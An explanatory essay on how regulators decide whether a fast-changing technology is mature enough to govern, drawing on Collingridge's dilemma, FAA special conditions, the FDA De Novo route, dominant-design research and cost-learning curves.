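# How regulators judge when a fast-moving technology is mature enough to govern

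## Why regulators ask whether a technology is mature

Governments often have to write rules for products that are still changing. For years, nobody could say with confidence what cars, passenger aircraft, medical devices or internet services would become or whom they would hurt. At some point in such a period, a legislature or agency must decide whether it knows enough, and whether the technology has settled enough, for a binding rule to work. People usually frame this as asking whether the technology is mature, meaning that its design, uses and costs change slowly enough for someone to describe them in advance.

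Regulators can act too early or too late. A premature rule is one that the government later withdraws or rewrites, or that firms evade, because the technology changed or the required measure did not yet work. A late rule arrives well after the evidence available at the time justified it. Waiting for more evidence makes a premature rule less likely but a late one more likely.

### The dilemma of control

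The best-known account of the problem is *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, reconstructs the argument from two conditions. To avoid harm, people must know that a technology has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it. Early on, in Collingridge's words, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify control. Once the consequences are plain, control "has become costly and slow". Collingridge used the example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but change had become very hard.

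Collingridge argued that a technology is hard to change once it has spread because many other technologies rely on it and must change too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, adds a political reason, which is that groups with an interest in keeping the technology gather around it and obstruct control. Entrenchment is the usual word for this growth of investment, dependence and political influence that makes a technology hard to change.

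The "pacing problem", which is closely related to Collingridge's dilemma, is that technologies change faster than governments can write and revise rules. The OECD's *Regulating for the future* explains that faster development makes it harder for officials and everyone else involved to reach a shared understanding of the problem, and that governments have traditionally written rules with a "set and forget" approach. A quicker legislature would ease the pacing problem but do much less about the dilemma, since a government able to pass laws overnight in 1908 would still not have known what cars would do to the air.

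Collingridge held that people make early decisions about a technology in ignorance, unable to predict the outcomes well enough to weigh them, and he did not think better forecasting would help. He advised preferring "corrigible" choices, those where a mistake would come to light quickly and be easy to undo. He also recommended keeping several technical options open and building many small units instead of a few very large ones. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but engage much less with these remedies.

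Croy's objection to corrigibility is hard to answer. Making a technology easy to correct costs money. To decide how much to spend, a developer needs some idea of how frequent and how bad the mistakes will be, and Collingridge had ruled out that foresight. Croy responds by denying that ignorance is total. In 1990 someone could forecast the effects of an electric car far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast the effects of a petrol one, and most technologies fall somewhere between these two cases. This seems right, and it makes the regulator's question more manageable. Officials usually know something before it is too late to act, so they have to ask how much they know, about what, and whether it is enough for the particular rule they have in mind.

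### The same problem in medicine and in technical standards

Health technology assessors judge whether a treatment or device is worth a health service's money. Their version of the dilemma is known as Buxton's law, after the health economist Martin Buxton: "It is always too early, until suddenly, it is too late." *Scenario drafting to anticipate future developments in technology assessment* explains that an assessment needs enough patients, so doctors may have to adopt the technology widely before anyone has firm data on its benefits, but waiting for the data may keep a good treatment from people who need it. Keyhole removal of the gallbladder is a standard case of evaluation coming too late. According to *The challenges faced in the design, conduct and analysis*, a paper on surgical trials, surgeons adopted the operation rapidly and haphazardly, and the randomised trials came after much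 of the profession had made up its mind.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, has tried to ease this dilemma with provisional decisions. *NICE's early value assessment* (Lovell, Barnish and colleagues, 2025) describes the process, which NICE launched in 2022. After a review of about six months, NICE can recommend a product for use on condition that the maker collects specified evidence, most commonly for three years, before a full decision. By May 2025 NICE had published 21 of these assessments. Lovell and colleagues, who carry out such reviews themselves, worry that the agreements set no quality standards for the data and that a company that collects poor data faces no clear consequence beyond a higher risk of rejection. They also point out that hospitals are unlikely to recover their set-up costs if NICE later withdraws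 its support. These costs make even a provisional decision somewhat harder to reverse.

A market can commit to a technical standard without any government decision. The economic historian Paul David pointed out in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness* that delaying a standard to leave room for innovation slows the use of technologies that depend on compatibility. The delay also doesn't stop a de facto standard from emerging, and that standard may be a poor one. The people who make the commitment may know little about how the technology will be used. The Remington engineers who put the QWERTY layout on the first commercially successful typewriters did not imagine touch typing, and typists still use their layout. A standards body therefore has most influence before adoption spreads, which is also when it knows least about what users will need. Economists have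 formally modelled how long to wait for better information.

### Three things that "mature" can mean

When someone calls a technology too immature to regulate, they may mean that the technology itself is still changing or that knowledge of its risks is still unsettled. They may also mean that the regulator lacks the legal authority, technical staff or political backing to make and enforce a rule.

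A technology can be immature even when its risks are well understood. For example, if a new industrial process burns fuel and gives off a familiar pollutant, chemists and doctors already know where the pollutant goes and what it does, even if nobody has yet run the process at scale. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts most of the major successes in environmental, health and safety regulation over the past few decades as cases of this type, where known flows of energy and materials drove the risk whether the technology was old or new. With civil nuclear power, the risks are hard to calculate because accidents are rare and have complicated causes, but they are comparatively easy to control because the danger is concentrated in a small number of plants with technically competent operators.

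Readiness for regulation is therefore broader than technological maturity. A technology is ready for a given kind of rule when a regulator could write and enforce the rule and firms could meet it. Readiness depends heavily on the kind of rule. The table lists forms of action from lightest to heaviest.

| Form of action | What a firm must do | What has to be in place first |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish or hand over facts about a product | A way to identify the firms, and some idea of which facts to ask for |
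| Incident reporting | Report accidents and failures | A definition of an incident, and people able to recognise one |
| Voluntary standards | Follow a common specification if it chooses | Enough shared practice for experts to agree on a text |
| Performance-based rules | Reach a set result by any means | A measurable result that tracks the harm, and a test that works across designs |
| Prescriptive rules | Use a named part, design or procedure | A measure that works, and designs stable enough for it to go on fitting |
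| Licensing | Get permission before selling or operating | A regulator able to judge each application, and an idea of what is safe enough |

Light forms of regulation can start early, partly because they produce the knowledge that heavier forms need. But regulators still need to know which harms to look for. Croy notes that in 1908 nobody had the foresight or the means to monitor cars for air pollution. An incident-reporting law passed that year would presumably have recorded crashes but not smog. Voluntary standards are also weak because firms can leave them. The OECD cites X, formerly Twitter, which withdrew from the European Union's voluntary code on disinformation in May 2023.

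Further down the table, heavier forms of regulation no longer require a more mature technology. A performance-based rule tolerates design changes better than a prescriptive one does, but it requires better measurement. An inspector can see whether a car has a seat belt, but finding out how well the car protects its occupants takes a crash test that people trust. Licensing, the heaviest form, requires above all a capable regulator. It can handle products that differ a good deal from one another, as medicines do, because officials judge them one at a time.

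### Whether to wait

In *Agency Threats*, the legal scholar Tim Wu (2011) argues that agency threats are best justified when an industry is changing rapidly and the facts are unclear, and are much harder to justify in settled industries. By a threat he means a warning letter, a speech or a private meeting in which an agency signals that it may act, without making a rule. Formal rulemaking in a fast-moving field would produce long-lasting law based on poor information, while doing nothing would let the industry's norms and business models form without any public say.

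In a 2004 speech, Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told broadband companies to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including users' right to reach the applications of their choice. The FCC then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls. In less than a month the company signed a settlement and paid $15,000.

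Jerry Brito, in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, sees this episode as an agency getting its way without law, and notes that courts later found repeatedly that the FCC lacked authority to make internet rules of this sort. Three of his objections bear on timing. First, he argues that Wu offers a false choice between rules and inaction, because an agency can also open an inquiry, hold workshops, or start a rulemaking and stop it. Second, threats change what companies do, so a regulator's mistakes do harm even when no rule exists. Third, Wu's scheme requires telling dynamic industries from stable ones, and Brito thinks Wu has no coherent way to do this because nobody can calculate how predictable an industry is.

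The point about inquiries is weaker than it looks. An inquiry gathers facts but restrains nobody while it runs, and the FCC, which opened one in 2007, did not adopt rules until 2010. Wu was worried about roughly this kind of gap. The demand for a usable test is much stronger, and Brito's own case study supports it, perhaps more than he intended. He describes Buckyballs, small magnetic balls that two friends began selling as a desk toy in 2009 with $2,000 of capital. Children swallowed the magnets, and by Brito's account threats from the Consumer Product Safety Commission drove the company out of business. He says the toy fits Wu's definition of an industry in flux. The business was new, but a magnetic ball is a well-settled product, and the way it injured children soon became clear. Wu's definition of "flux" covers new markets, changing technologies and unknown risks, which call for different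 responses.

Gervais (2010), in *The Regulation of Inchoate Technologies*, comes closer to offering a test. An inchoate technology is one that is far from fully developed, and he holds that the risk of regulatory failure rises in proportion to how inchoate it is. He lists five signs:

- the technology is new;
- nobody can predict its future, its market players or its users' reactions;
- social norms about its use are shifting quickly;
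- a host of small start-ups is developing it, rather than established firms extending a product line;
- regulating it is itself risky, because a rule might cut off developments that no one can foresee.

Regulators can't judge whether a technology is mature by its novelty alone, because the uses of some new technologies are easier to foresee than others. In the 1920s nobody knew whether passenger aviation would be profitable, but people could picture how it would work if it was, and could guess what a safety rule might cost the industry. Nobody could have made similar guesses about the uses of Michael Faraday's discoveries in electromagnetism when he made them.

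Gervais considers the objection that an unformed technology is easier to shape and that early rules do less economic damage. He accepts the point about damage but still thinks early rules are more likely to miss their aim. His argument is partly circular because he counts the risk of regulating as a sign that a technology is inchoate, then uses inchoateness to predict that risk. The other signs can be tested empirically, but he supports his claim that risk rises in proportion to inchoateness with examples and does not measure the relation.

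He also allows early action where the precautionary principle applies, that is, where the possible harm is grave enough to justify acting before the evidence is complete. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* similarly says that ethical assessment should usually keep pace with technical readiness but may go further when the consequences could be catastrophic, as long as there is some indication that the technology is feasible.

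Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risk*, attacks the patience that Gervais recommends. American agencies must meet a high standard of information before they can regulate, so they put off rules while the effects of a technology are uncertain. During the wait the young industry consolidates and gains political influence. By the time the agency can justify a rule, the industry can block it. Wansley applies the argument to fracking, e-cigarettes and self-driving cars, and proposes that agencies have the power to impose a moratorium on a risky new technology while they organise experiments to learn about its dangers. (The US moratorium on most passenger-safety rules for commercial spaceflight works the other way round: it holds back the regulator and lets the industry fly.)

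Wansley expects an industry's growth to strengthen the opponents of regulation. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that where the risks are well understood, advocates of control often lose at first and then gain ground, because a bigger industry does more visible harm and because engineers find cheaper ways to reduce it. Both can be true of different risks. Catching up later works only if the damage in the meantime is reversible, and the pattern comes from hazards whose mechanisms people already knew. For unfamiliar hazards, Wansley's worry is more persuasive, but so is the main doubt about his remedy, which is that small experiments can't reveal effects that appear only when millions of people use a technology. An experiment on a few hundred cars in 1908, for example, would not have revealed the smog.

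### The signals regulators use

All of these positions assume that someone can tell how mature a technology is. In practice, regulators rely on signals, which are observable facts they take as evidence of maturity or readiness. Most of the common signals concern the technology or its risks, and none directly shows whether the regulator is able to govern the technology.

- Stable product categories: makers, buyers and officials use the same names for the same kinds of product, year after year.
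- A dominant design: most makers have adopted one product architecture and now improve it in small steps.
- Cost curves: unit costs have fallen along a learning curve, which relates them to the total number of units made so far, and have begun to level off.
- Incident data: accidents and failures, divided by exposure (the miles, flights, users or hours in which they happened).
- Proven safety measures: precautions that demonstrably work and that firms can already apply, often set down in a consensus standard, a specification that industry and other experts agree in a standards body.

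## Stable product categories and dominant designs

Every binding rule has to define the products it covers, and its writers can only describe products they know or can imagine. When a new product differs in a way they did not foresee, officials have no good options. They can leave it outside the rule, apply safety requirements meant for something else, or rewrite the rule while the product waits. US aviation standards for batteries, for example, were written when officials knew only nickel-cadmium and lead-acid aircraft batteries. Lithium batteries hold more energy, contain a flammable liquid and can overheat in a way that spreads from cell to cell, and the older requirements don't deal adequately with these dangers.

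Two American agencies have standing procedures for products that do not fit existing definitions. Both decide such cases one at a time and can turn their decisions into general rules. Their records also nearly measure how stable a product category is.

### Special conditions for aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. Under *14 C.F.R. § 21.16*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, the FAA writes special conditions for a design when the ordinary safety standards fall short "because of a novel or unusual design feature". Special conditions, which § 11.19 defines as regulations for a particular aircraft design, must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the ordinary standards.

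In September 2024 the manufacturer Textron applied to change the certificate for a family of business jets so that their emergency lights could run on rechargeable lithium batteries. According to the FAA's *Special Conditions* for these jets (2026), officials found that lithium batteries fail in ways the existing battery standard did not cover, so they wrote nine requirements to replace four paragraphs of it. Among other things, each battery must keep its cells at safe temperatures and pressures, prevent runaway overheating, and disconnect itself from the charger if it gets too hot. The requirements became part of the legal basis for the jets' certificate. They will also apply if Textron adds the feature to another model on that certificate, but they do not bind other manufacturers.

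The FAA skipped the usual public comment before issuing these conditions because it had already published much the same text several times without receiving a substantive comment. It still described lithium batteries as novel. On the same day, it published special conditions for an electric aircraft engine made by ZeroAvia, again for a "novel or unusual" feature. The FAA uses the phrase both for an engine that works on a different principle from those the standards were written for and for a battery it has dealt with repeatedly.

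When similar cases recur, the FAA can replace case-by-case decisions with a general rule, as it did for the interference that radar, radio and television transmitters cause in aircraft electronics. The FAA's *High-Intensity Radiated Fields (HIRF) Protection for Aircraft Electrical and Electronic Systems* (2007) explains that these fields posed little threat to earlier generations of aircraft. In the late 1970s, manufacturers first proposed civil aircraft with electronic flight controls, displays and engine controls, which are more easily disrupted. The agency then handled the danger one design at a time. It issued a special condition for modified Cessna 550 jets in 1995 and published another for the Cessna 650 in July 2007, ten days before the general rule.

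The general rule still works as a definition, partly because it names no component and classifies equipment by what would happen if it failed. The strictest tests apply to any electrical or electronic system whose failure would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Lighter tests apply where a failure would only make the aircraft less capable or the crew less able to cope. An engineer can apply these categories to a computer that nobody had designed in 2007. The earlier cases also eased the transition to the general rule. Manufacturers argued that equipment approved under special conditions should not have to go through a new set of tests. The FAA agreed that many of these systems had a proven service history and let makers keep installing them for five years under the old approvals.

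Nearly thirty years passed between the first designs and the general rule. Section 21.16 does not specify how many repeated special conditions should lead the agency to write a general rule, and the number can be high, as it was for lithium batteries. The FAA also let special conditions accumulate for helicopters. It later issued a rule updating its rotorcraft certification standards to fit modern designs, partly to reduce or end the need for some of those conditions.

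### The De Novo route for medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated medical devices since 1976, mostly by asking whether a new device resembles an old one. In the usual procedure, called 510(k) after a section of the law, the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, known as the predicate (Aboy, Crespo and Stern, 2024, *Beyond the 510(k)*). The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA sorts devices into about 1,700 generic types. About 99% of the more than 155,000 devices it has allowed onto the market since 1976 came through the 510(k) procedure.

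For two decades, the law automatically put any device without a predicate in class III, the group for high-risk products, however harmless the device was. Its maker then needed premarket approval, which takes much more evidence. Makers therefore had a strong reason to describe new devices as if they were old ones, and to avoid innovations that might make them too different.

Congress created the De Novo route in 1997 to correct this, but a maker could use it only after the FDA had rejected its ordinary 510(k) application. For fifteen years there were at most ten De Novo cases a year. In 2012 Congress let makers apply directly, and there were more than twenty cases in every year from 2013 to 2022. Aboy and colleagues find that 97% of the cases since 2017 were direct applications. The FDA did not issue full regulations for the process until *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021),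 24 years after Congress created the route.

The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* sets out how the route works now:

1. The maker concludes that no device on the market could serve as a predicate, or learns this from a rejected 510(k) application.
2. It sends the FDA a description of the device, evidence of its benefits and risks, and a proposal for which class it belongs in.
3. The FDA searches the existing device types to confirm that none of them fits.
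4. It decides whether the general controls that apply to all devices would make this one reasonably safe and effective, either alone or together with special controls written for its type.
5. If they would, and the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks, the FDA authorises the device and writes a new classification regulation for the type. Later makers can then use the device as a predicate. If not, the device stays in class III.

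Apple's heart-monitoring software for its watch went through these steps. The FDA had no category for it because existing electrocardiograph devices required a prescription and Apple wanted to sell directly to consumers. Aboy and colleagues count five later clearances that relied on the new category, three for Apple and one each for Samsung and Fitbit.

The FAA may approve the same feature for decades before it writes a general rule, whereas the FDA writes one after a single device. The FDA's approach gives the first maker considerable influence over the category, and officials must decide how broad the category should be after seeing only one device. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes a narrow category, software that spots lesions during a colonoscopy, and a broad one, software that points out any clinically important area in a digital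 pathology image. More later devices will fit the broad category, but its special controls have to suit a wider range of products.

Case-by-case judgement is also slow. FDA classification orders cite a legal duty to decide within 120 days, but Aboy and colleagues report that decisions took 338 days on average, ranging from less than one month to more than 30 months. An ordinary 510(k) review took 150 days.

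### The share of products that fit no category

Both systems suggest a simple signal, the share of new products in a given period that existing definitions do not fit. A low and steady share would suggest that the categories are stable. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for 2025 gives the numbers for devices. The last column divides De Novo requests by the sum of De Novo requests and 510(k) applications.

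| Financial year | De Novo requests | 510(k) applications | Share with no existing category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 69 | 3,830 | 1.8% |
| 2021 | 63 | 4,084 | 1.5% |
| 2022 | 80 | 3,858 | 2.0% |
| 2023 | 97 | 3,976 | 2.4% |
| 2024 | 78 | 3,657 | 2.1% |
| 2025 | 69 | 4,151 | 1.6% |

By this measure American medical devices are very stable, though the result depends on what one counts. Aboy and colleagues put the share at about 1%, based on 374 De Novo cases between 1997 and August 2023, of which 371 led to a new product code. That total is far too small to include every request the FDA received, so it evidently covers only those granted. For 2025 the consultancy Emergo by UL, in *US FDA issues 2025 annual report*, found 27 De Novo authorisations against 3,238 510(k) clearances, also a little under 1%. Counting only successes leaves out devices that the agency turned down or whose makers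 gave up, some of which may have been the hardest to classify.

The FDA also uses a wider idea of novelty when it describes its own work. Its device centre reported authorising 124 novel devices in 2025. Emergo by UL found 27 De Novo authorisations and 41 original premarket approvals, which account for at most 68 of these. At least 56 must have come through other procedures, some probably as equivalents of older products.

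If officials stretch the old product categories far enough, the share of products that don't fit stays low even while the products change a great deal. Aboy and colleagues describe a modern digital cough detector that the FDA cleared as equivalent to a medical magnetic tape recorder. They also note that the reviews concentrate on hardware, so a device with an entirely new algorithm may count as equivalent to a predicate device that has no similar algorithm.

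The FAA's records have the opposite bias. An aircraft with lithium batteries counts as a misfit because nobody has updated the standard, even though engineers and officials know the hazard well. The agency numbers its special conditions for large aeroplanes. Number 313 covered two Cessna models in February 2006, number 740 covered several Airbus models in December 2018, and number 887 went to Textron in March 2026. If the numbers run without gaps, the FAA issued about 33 a year between 2006 and 2018 and about 20 a year after that. The drop might mean that aircraft designs are settling down, but it might equally mean that general rules such as the one on radiated fields have removed the most common repeats, or that manufacturers have applied for fewer changes. The serial numbers count special conditions but not applications, so they cannot settle the question.

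A regulator would learn more by counting first-time misfits and repeated misfits separately. A steady flow of first-time misfits suggests the technology is still changing. Repeated misfits of the same kind suggest the technology has settled and the rulebook is out of date. The regulator then has good reason to write a general rule. Lithium batteries would have moved from the first count to the second long ago.

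Aboy and colleagues call it misleading to compare De Novo requests with 510(k) applications, because the FDA can create a category only once, while any number of similar products can follow. A few popular inventions with many imitators would therefore produce a low share of De Novo requests even in a period of rapid change. Aboy and colleagues expect these requests to accelerate when innovation is intense and then to plateau, which makes the trend more informative than the level at any one time. But trends can also have legal causes. De Novo cases rose after 2012 because Congress had removed an obstacle, not because devices had suddenly become twice as novel.

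### What makes a design dominant

Product categories depend on how officials draw them, but innovation researchers look at the products themselves and ask whether most makers have settled on the same architecture. William Abernathy and James Utterback introduced the idea of a dominant design in the 1970s after studying the car industry. In their account, an industry passes through three phases, usually called fluid, transitional and specific.

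In the fluid phase, nobody knows what the technology can do or what its users will want, so firms try many designs and learn from the results. The transitional phase begins when one firm produces a model that appeals to a broad group of users. This model often combines features from earlier products rather than introducing a radical invention. It takes a large share of the market, and competitors have to imitate it or leave. In the specific phase, the product is standard, and firms put more effort into making it cheaply with specialised equipment than into changing its design. Prescriptive rules need stable designs, so they have the best chance of lasting if officials write them in this phase.

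*Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs* (Murmann and Frenken, 2006) reviewed the available empirical studies and found that researchers did not agree on how to recognise a dominant design. In the most exact test, from Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman, a design is dominant when a single configuration, or a narrow range of them, accounts for more than 50% of new product sales or new process installations and keeps a 50% share for at least four years. Abernathy had set a stricter standard, that the design should spread almost completely through the industry.

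Murmann and Frenken prefer to treat dominance as a matter of degree. A researcher could use a lower threshold, such as 30%, or a measure of variety such as the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. If one design has 60% of sales and two rivals have 20% each, the index is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04, or 0.44. If forty designs with 1% each make up the remaining 40%, the index falls to about 0.36. Both markets would pass the 50% test, but the second has many more experimental designs, one of which may become the leading product next year.

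Researchers also disagree about whether a dominant design lasts. Utterback and Fernando Suarez found that one design emerged in every industry they examined and stayed for as long as customers bought the product. Anderson and Tushman describe a cycle in which a breakthrough upsets the established design, a period of competition follows, and a new design takes over. A regulator who accepts the first account can treat a dominant design as permanent, while one who accepts the second would expect to eventually replace any rule tied to it.

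Scholars also disagree about which industries the theory covers. Anderson and Tushman apply it to any technology free of patent interference, while others limit it to mass markets or to complex assembled products. It is therefore unclear whether the theory applies to software, including AI models.

### Cores, parts and levels

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers looking at different levels of detail. Abernathy found that the internal combustion engine had beaten steam and electricity to become the dominant car engine by 1902, and that the V-8 became the dominant engine in the 1930s. These findings can both be true, because the first concerns the engine's basic principle and the second concerns the arrangement of its cylinders. Whether two products share a design depends on how closely they are compared, so anyone who claims that a technology has a dominant design has to specify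 the level of detail.

Murmann and Frenken propose treating a product as a hierarchy of systems. An aeroplane contains wings, which contain flaps, which contain rivets. Each level can go through its own cycle of experimentation before its design settles, so the whole can be stable while a part is still changing. The overall architecture of Textron's jets was long settled when the lithium battery brought new hazards into one small subsystem. Special conditions suit such cases well because the FAA can replace a few paragraphs about batteries and leave the rest of the standards alone.

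Murmann and Frenken borrow the term pleiotropy from biology, where it means the number of traits that one gene affects. In a product, it is the number of functions that change when a designer changes one component. Components with high pleiotropy form the core, and the others form the periphery. Changing a core component is risky because improving one function may spoil several others, so designers tend to leave the core alone once it works. Murmann and Frenken therefore say that a product category has a dominant design when most of its products use the same technologies for their core components.

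Early gliders show how agreement on a few features narrows the range of possible designs. Researchers before the Wright brothers tried between 1 and 80 wings, in various shapes and positions, with several kinds of tail. Multiplying the options for nine features gives 12,960,000 possible gliders. If designers agree on four of those features (the number of wings, their configuration, their placement and their angle), only 6,000 possibilities remain. Such agreement makes the regulator's job far easier, although the remaining designs may still differ in ways the regulator doesn't expect.

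Cars followed this pattern. Early designers argued about engines, steering and whether to build in wood or metal. Once they had settled on petrol engines, steering wheels and metal bodies, they turned to peripheral parts such as lamps, seats, belts and catalytic converters. Safety and pollution rules later covered several of these. Murmann and Frenken quote the economist Kim Clark's observation that electric cars would have given designers a different set of problems, centred on battery chemistry and motor design. A government that wrote detailed rules for car engines before 1902 would have had to guess which set of problems designers would end up working on.

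Products can become more varied even as their core technology settles. Studies of tractors found that the machines came to offer a wider variety of services while their technology was standardising, because makers could build many versions on a common base. A regulator who looked only at the variety on sale might have wrongly concluded that the technology was still unsettled.

Murmann and Frenken suggest grouping products by their operational principle, meaning the way the parts work together to do the job, and definitions could be written on the same basis. An aeroplane gets its lift from wings and its thrust from a propeller or jet, a helicopter gets both from its rotor, and a rocket needs neither wings nor propellers. A definition based on the operational principle can still apply after many components have changed. It works less well for hybrids such as the tiltrotor, which takes off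 like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane.

### Judging a design in real time

Anderson and Tushman hold that people can recognise a dominant design only in retrospect. Under their test, a design that passed 50% of sales last year must keep that share for three more years to qualify. Until then, a regulator can't tell whether its lead will last. The test also counts new sales, not products in use. Where products last for decades, many people may still depend on designs that no longer sell.

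A design that passes the test may not stay dominant. Murmann and Frenken's review includes an earlier study by Frenken, Paolo Saviotti and Michel Trommetter, which compared models of several products by features such as the type and number of engines and measured how often the same combinations recurred. Helicopters converged on one rotor and two turboshaft engines, and microcomputers also became less varied. Aircraft had a dominant design only from 1933 to 1942, and motorcycles only from 1937 to 1949. Variety then increased because both products came to serve a wider range of purposes, and different designs suited different purposes.

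By 1938, aeroplane designs had been converging for five years, longer than Anderson and Tushman require, so a regulator could reasonably have concluded that the technology had matured. The convergence ended within another four years. A rule prescribing the number or type of engines would have become outdated, while a rule about wing strength would presumably have lasted much longer, because aeroplanes still got their lift from fixed wings. This example is limited evidence, since the study counted models and a test based on sales might give different dates. Still, it shows that a technology's designs can diverge because it has succeeded and found new uses, which is hard to predict from market shares alone.

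This suggests that a regulator working in real time should ask whether the component or function a rule depends on has stopped changing and would be costly for designers to change, rather than whether the technology as a whole has a dominant design. If a rule concerns a core component that most makers share, officials can be fairly confident that the rule will fit next year's products. A rule about a peripheral component may need an easy procedure for exceptions, such as special conditions, because designers can change such components cheaply and often do.

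### Whether early rules create the dominant design

A rule can help decide which design becomes dominant. Murmann and Frenken's review lists several explanations for dominance, some of which give chance a large role. If larger production lowers costs, or if users want whatever their friends and suppliers already have, a small early lead tends to grow, and the better product may not win. Sony's Betamax video format reached the market before VHS, but VHS won, which some scholars attribute to the wide licensing of the format by its maker, JVC. An early rule that happened to suit one design could also give that design a small lead that grows.

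In some industries, market competition alone did not determine the dominant design. Studies in the review attribute the dominant design in radio transmitters partly to government involvement, and those in nuclear power stations and flight simulators to negotiation among the organisations with a stake in the technology. Such negotiation is more likely for complex products, which cost too much to develop for many alternatives to compete in the market.

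The De Novo route shows how a rule can favour the first design. To support its electrocardiogram software, Apple ran a clinical study of 602 people at five sites. The resulting regulation requires makers of similar software to run clinical tests too. Aboy and colleagues point out that a first applicant can argue for special controls that its rivals will struggle to meet, particularly if it has a large private dataset for training and testing an algorithm. The first applicant may also hold patents on the technology. A rival must then either tell the FDA that its device is equivalent to the patented one, which comes close to admitting infringement, or risk failing the equivalence test.

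The effect can run the other way. About a fifth of De Novo devices reached the market without a pivotal clinical study, and in those cases the pioneer has paid to establish the new category, while followers enter it cheaply. Under either outcome, followers gain by resembling the first device. The share of devices that fit no existing category is therefore weaker evidence of maturity, since some of the apparent stability of medical devices comes from a procedure that rewards makers for matching existing categories.

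A committee or agency that sets a standard can later revise it. Funk, in *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs*, studied audio and video recording equipment and found that committees chose and updated most of the modular designs that became dominant. Radio stations and music companies needed to exchange tapes, so they agreed on tape sizes and speeds and revised the agreements several times. Music studios, for example, went from 30 inches per second to 15. Funk argues that users who care most about performance will accept such updates more readily than consumers, who care more about whether a new machine plays their old recordings. If this is right, an early rule is most likely to lock in a design in consumer markets where compatibility matters. Funk studied a single industry, chosen partly because standards mattered so much in it, and warns against generalising too freely.

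A rule that specifies the performance required is much less likely to favor one technology than a rule that names a technology. The FAA's rule on radiated fields, for example, specifies what an aircraft's electronics must withstand and lets manufacturers use shielding, different circuits or anything else that works. Even so, older systems approved under special conditions were exempt for five years from tests that newer ones had to pass, provided their makers had not changed the design in ways that would invalidate the original results.

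## What falling and settled costs tell a regulator

Even a rule that leaves firms free to choose their own design costs them something, and regulators often hesitate to require a measure until it is cheap. They may also take a levelling price as a sign that engineers have finished changing a product. Both judgements depend on how costs fall. The usual description is Wright's law, named after the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright, who suggested it in 1936:

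cost = a·x^(−b)

Here x is the total number of units made so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how quickly costs fall. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage fall in cost per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). With b = 0.32, 2^(−b) is about 0.80 and the learning rate is about 20%. A battery that costs $1,000 at a total of 1,000 units would cost about $800 at 2,000 units, $640 at 4,000 and $510 at 8,000.

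Wright's law relates cost to cumulative output, not time, so a price can level off while learning continues. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 batteries a year and never expands. Its total output doubles in the second year, but the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four. Each doubling still cuts the cost by 20%. A regulator who saw yearly prices flatten might conclude that the technology had matured, when sales had stopped growing. If a new market opened, the price could fall quickly again.

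### Low, slow or predictable

People who call a technology's costs settled may mean that the price is low, that it is falling slowly, or that it is falling predictably. These often don't occur together, as the prices of three energy technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) show. After inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890, but its price has fluctuated by a factor of about three. Nuclear electricity has become two or three times more expensive since the early plants. Solar modules got cheaper by about 10% a year from 1980 to 2013. That trend was steady enough to plan around, even though for most of that time the modules were not cheap and their price was falling quickly.

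A rule that makes firms sell or install a particular product needs the price to be low enough on the day the rule takes effect. The price can still be falling then, since that only makes compliance easier. A slow decline in price matters more when a rule picks one technology over another, or writes a sum of money into law, because a rival that improves faster can make the choice a poor one. Farmer and Lafond imagine a competitor that cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and was not improving. If past trends continued, solar would have an even chance of being cheaper by about 2024.

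Predictable prices matter for any rule with a long lead time. Carmakers, for example, need years to design a model and build a factory, so a government that waits for a low price before it legislates will get the product several years later than it could have. If it can forecast the price, it can pass the law early and set the deadline for when the product should be affordable.

### How far ahead anyone can forecast a cost

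Farmer and Lafond tested how well past cost trends predict future costs. They collected cost histories for 66 technologies, including milk, transistors, industrial chemicals and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. For each technology and every possible starting date, they calculated the average yearly change in cost over the previous five years and extended it up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what had happened.

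In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed trend plus a random shock, and later years do not cancel the shocks out. The simple form of the result is:

error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

σ is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of years of past data. The first term grows because every additional year brings another shock. The second reflects the fact that the forecaster has only estimated the trend, and a slightly wrong trend takes the forecast further off course every year.

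For solar modules, σ was 0.15, and Farmer and Lafond had 33 years of data. For a forecast ten years ahead, the variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 100/33), or about 0.29, and its square root is 0.54. The calculation uses logarithms, so the actual price should be within a factor of about 1.7 (e^0.54) of the forecast roughly two times in three. The table gives this factor for other horizons, and for a technology with the same σ but only ten years of data.

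| Years ahead | With 10 years of data | With 33 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

Farmer and Lafond observed squared forecast errors about twice as large as the simple form predicts, because years of unusually fast progress tend to follow one another. Doubling the variance to account for this raises the ten-year factor for solar from 1.7 to a little over 2.

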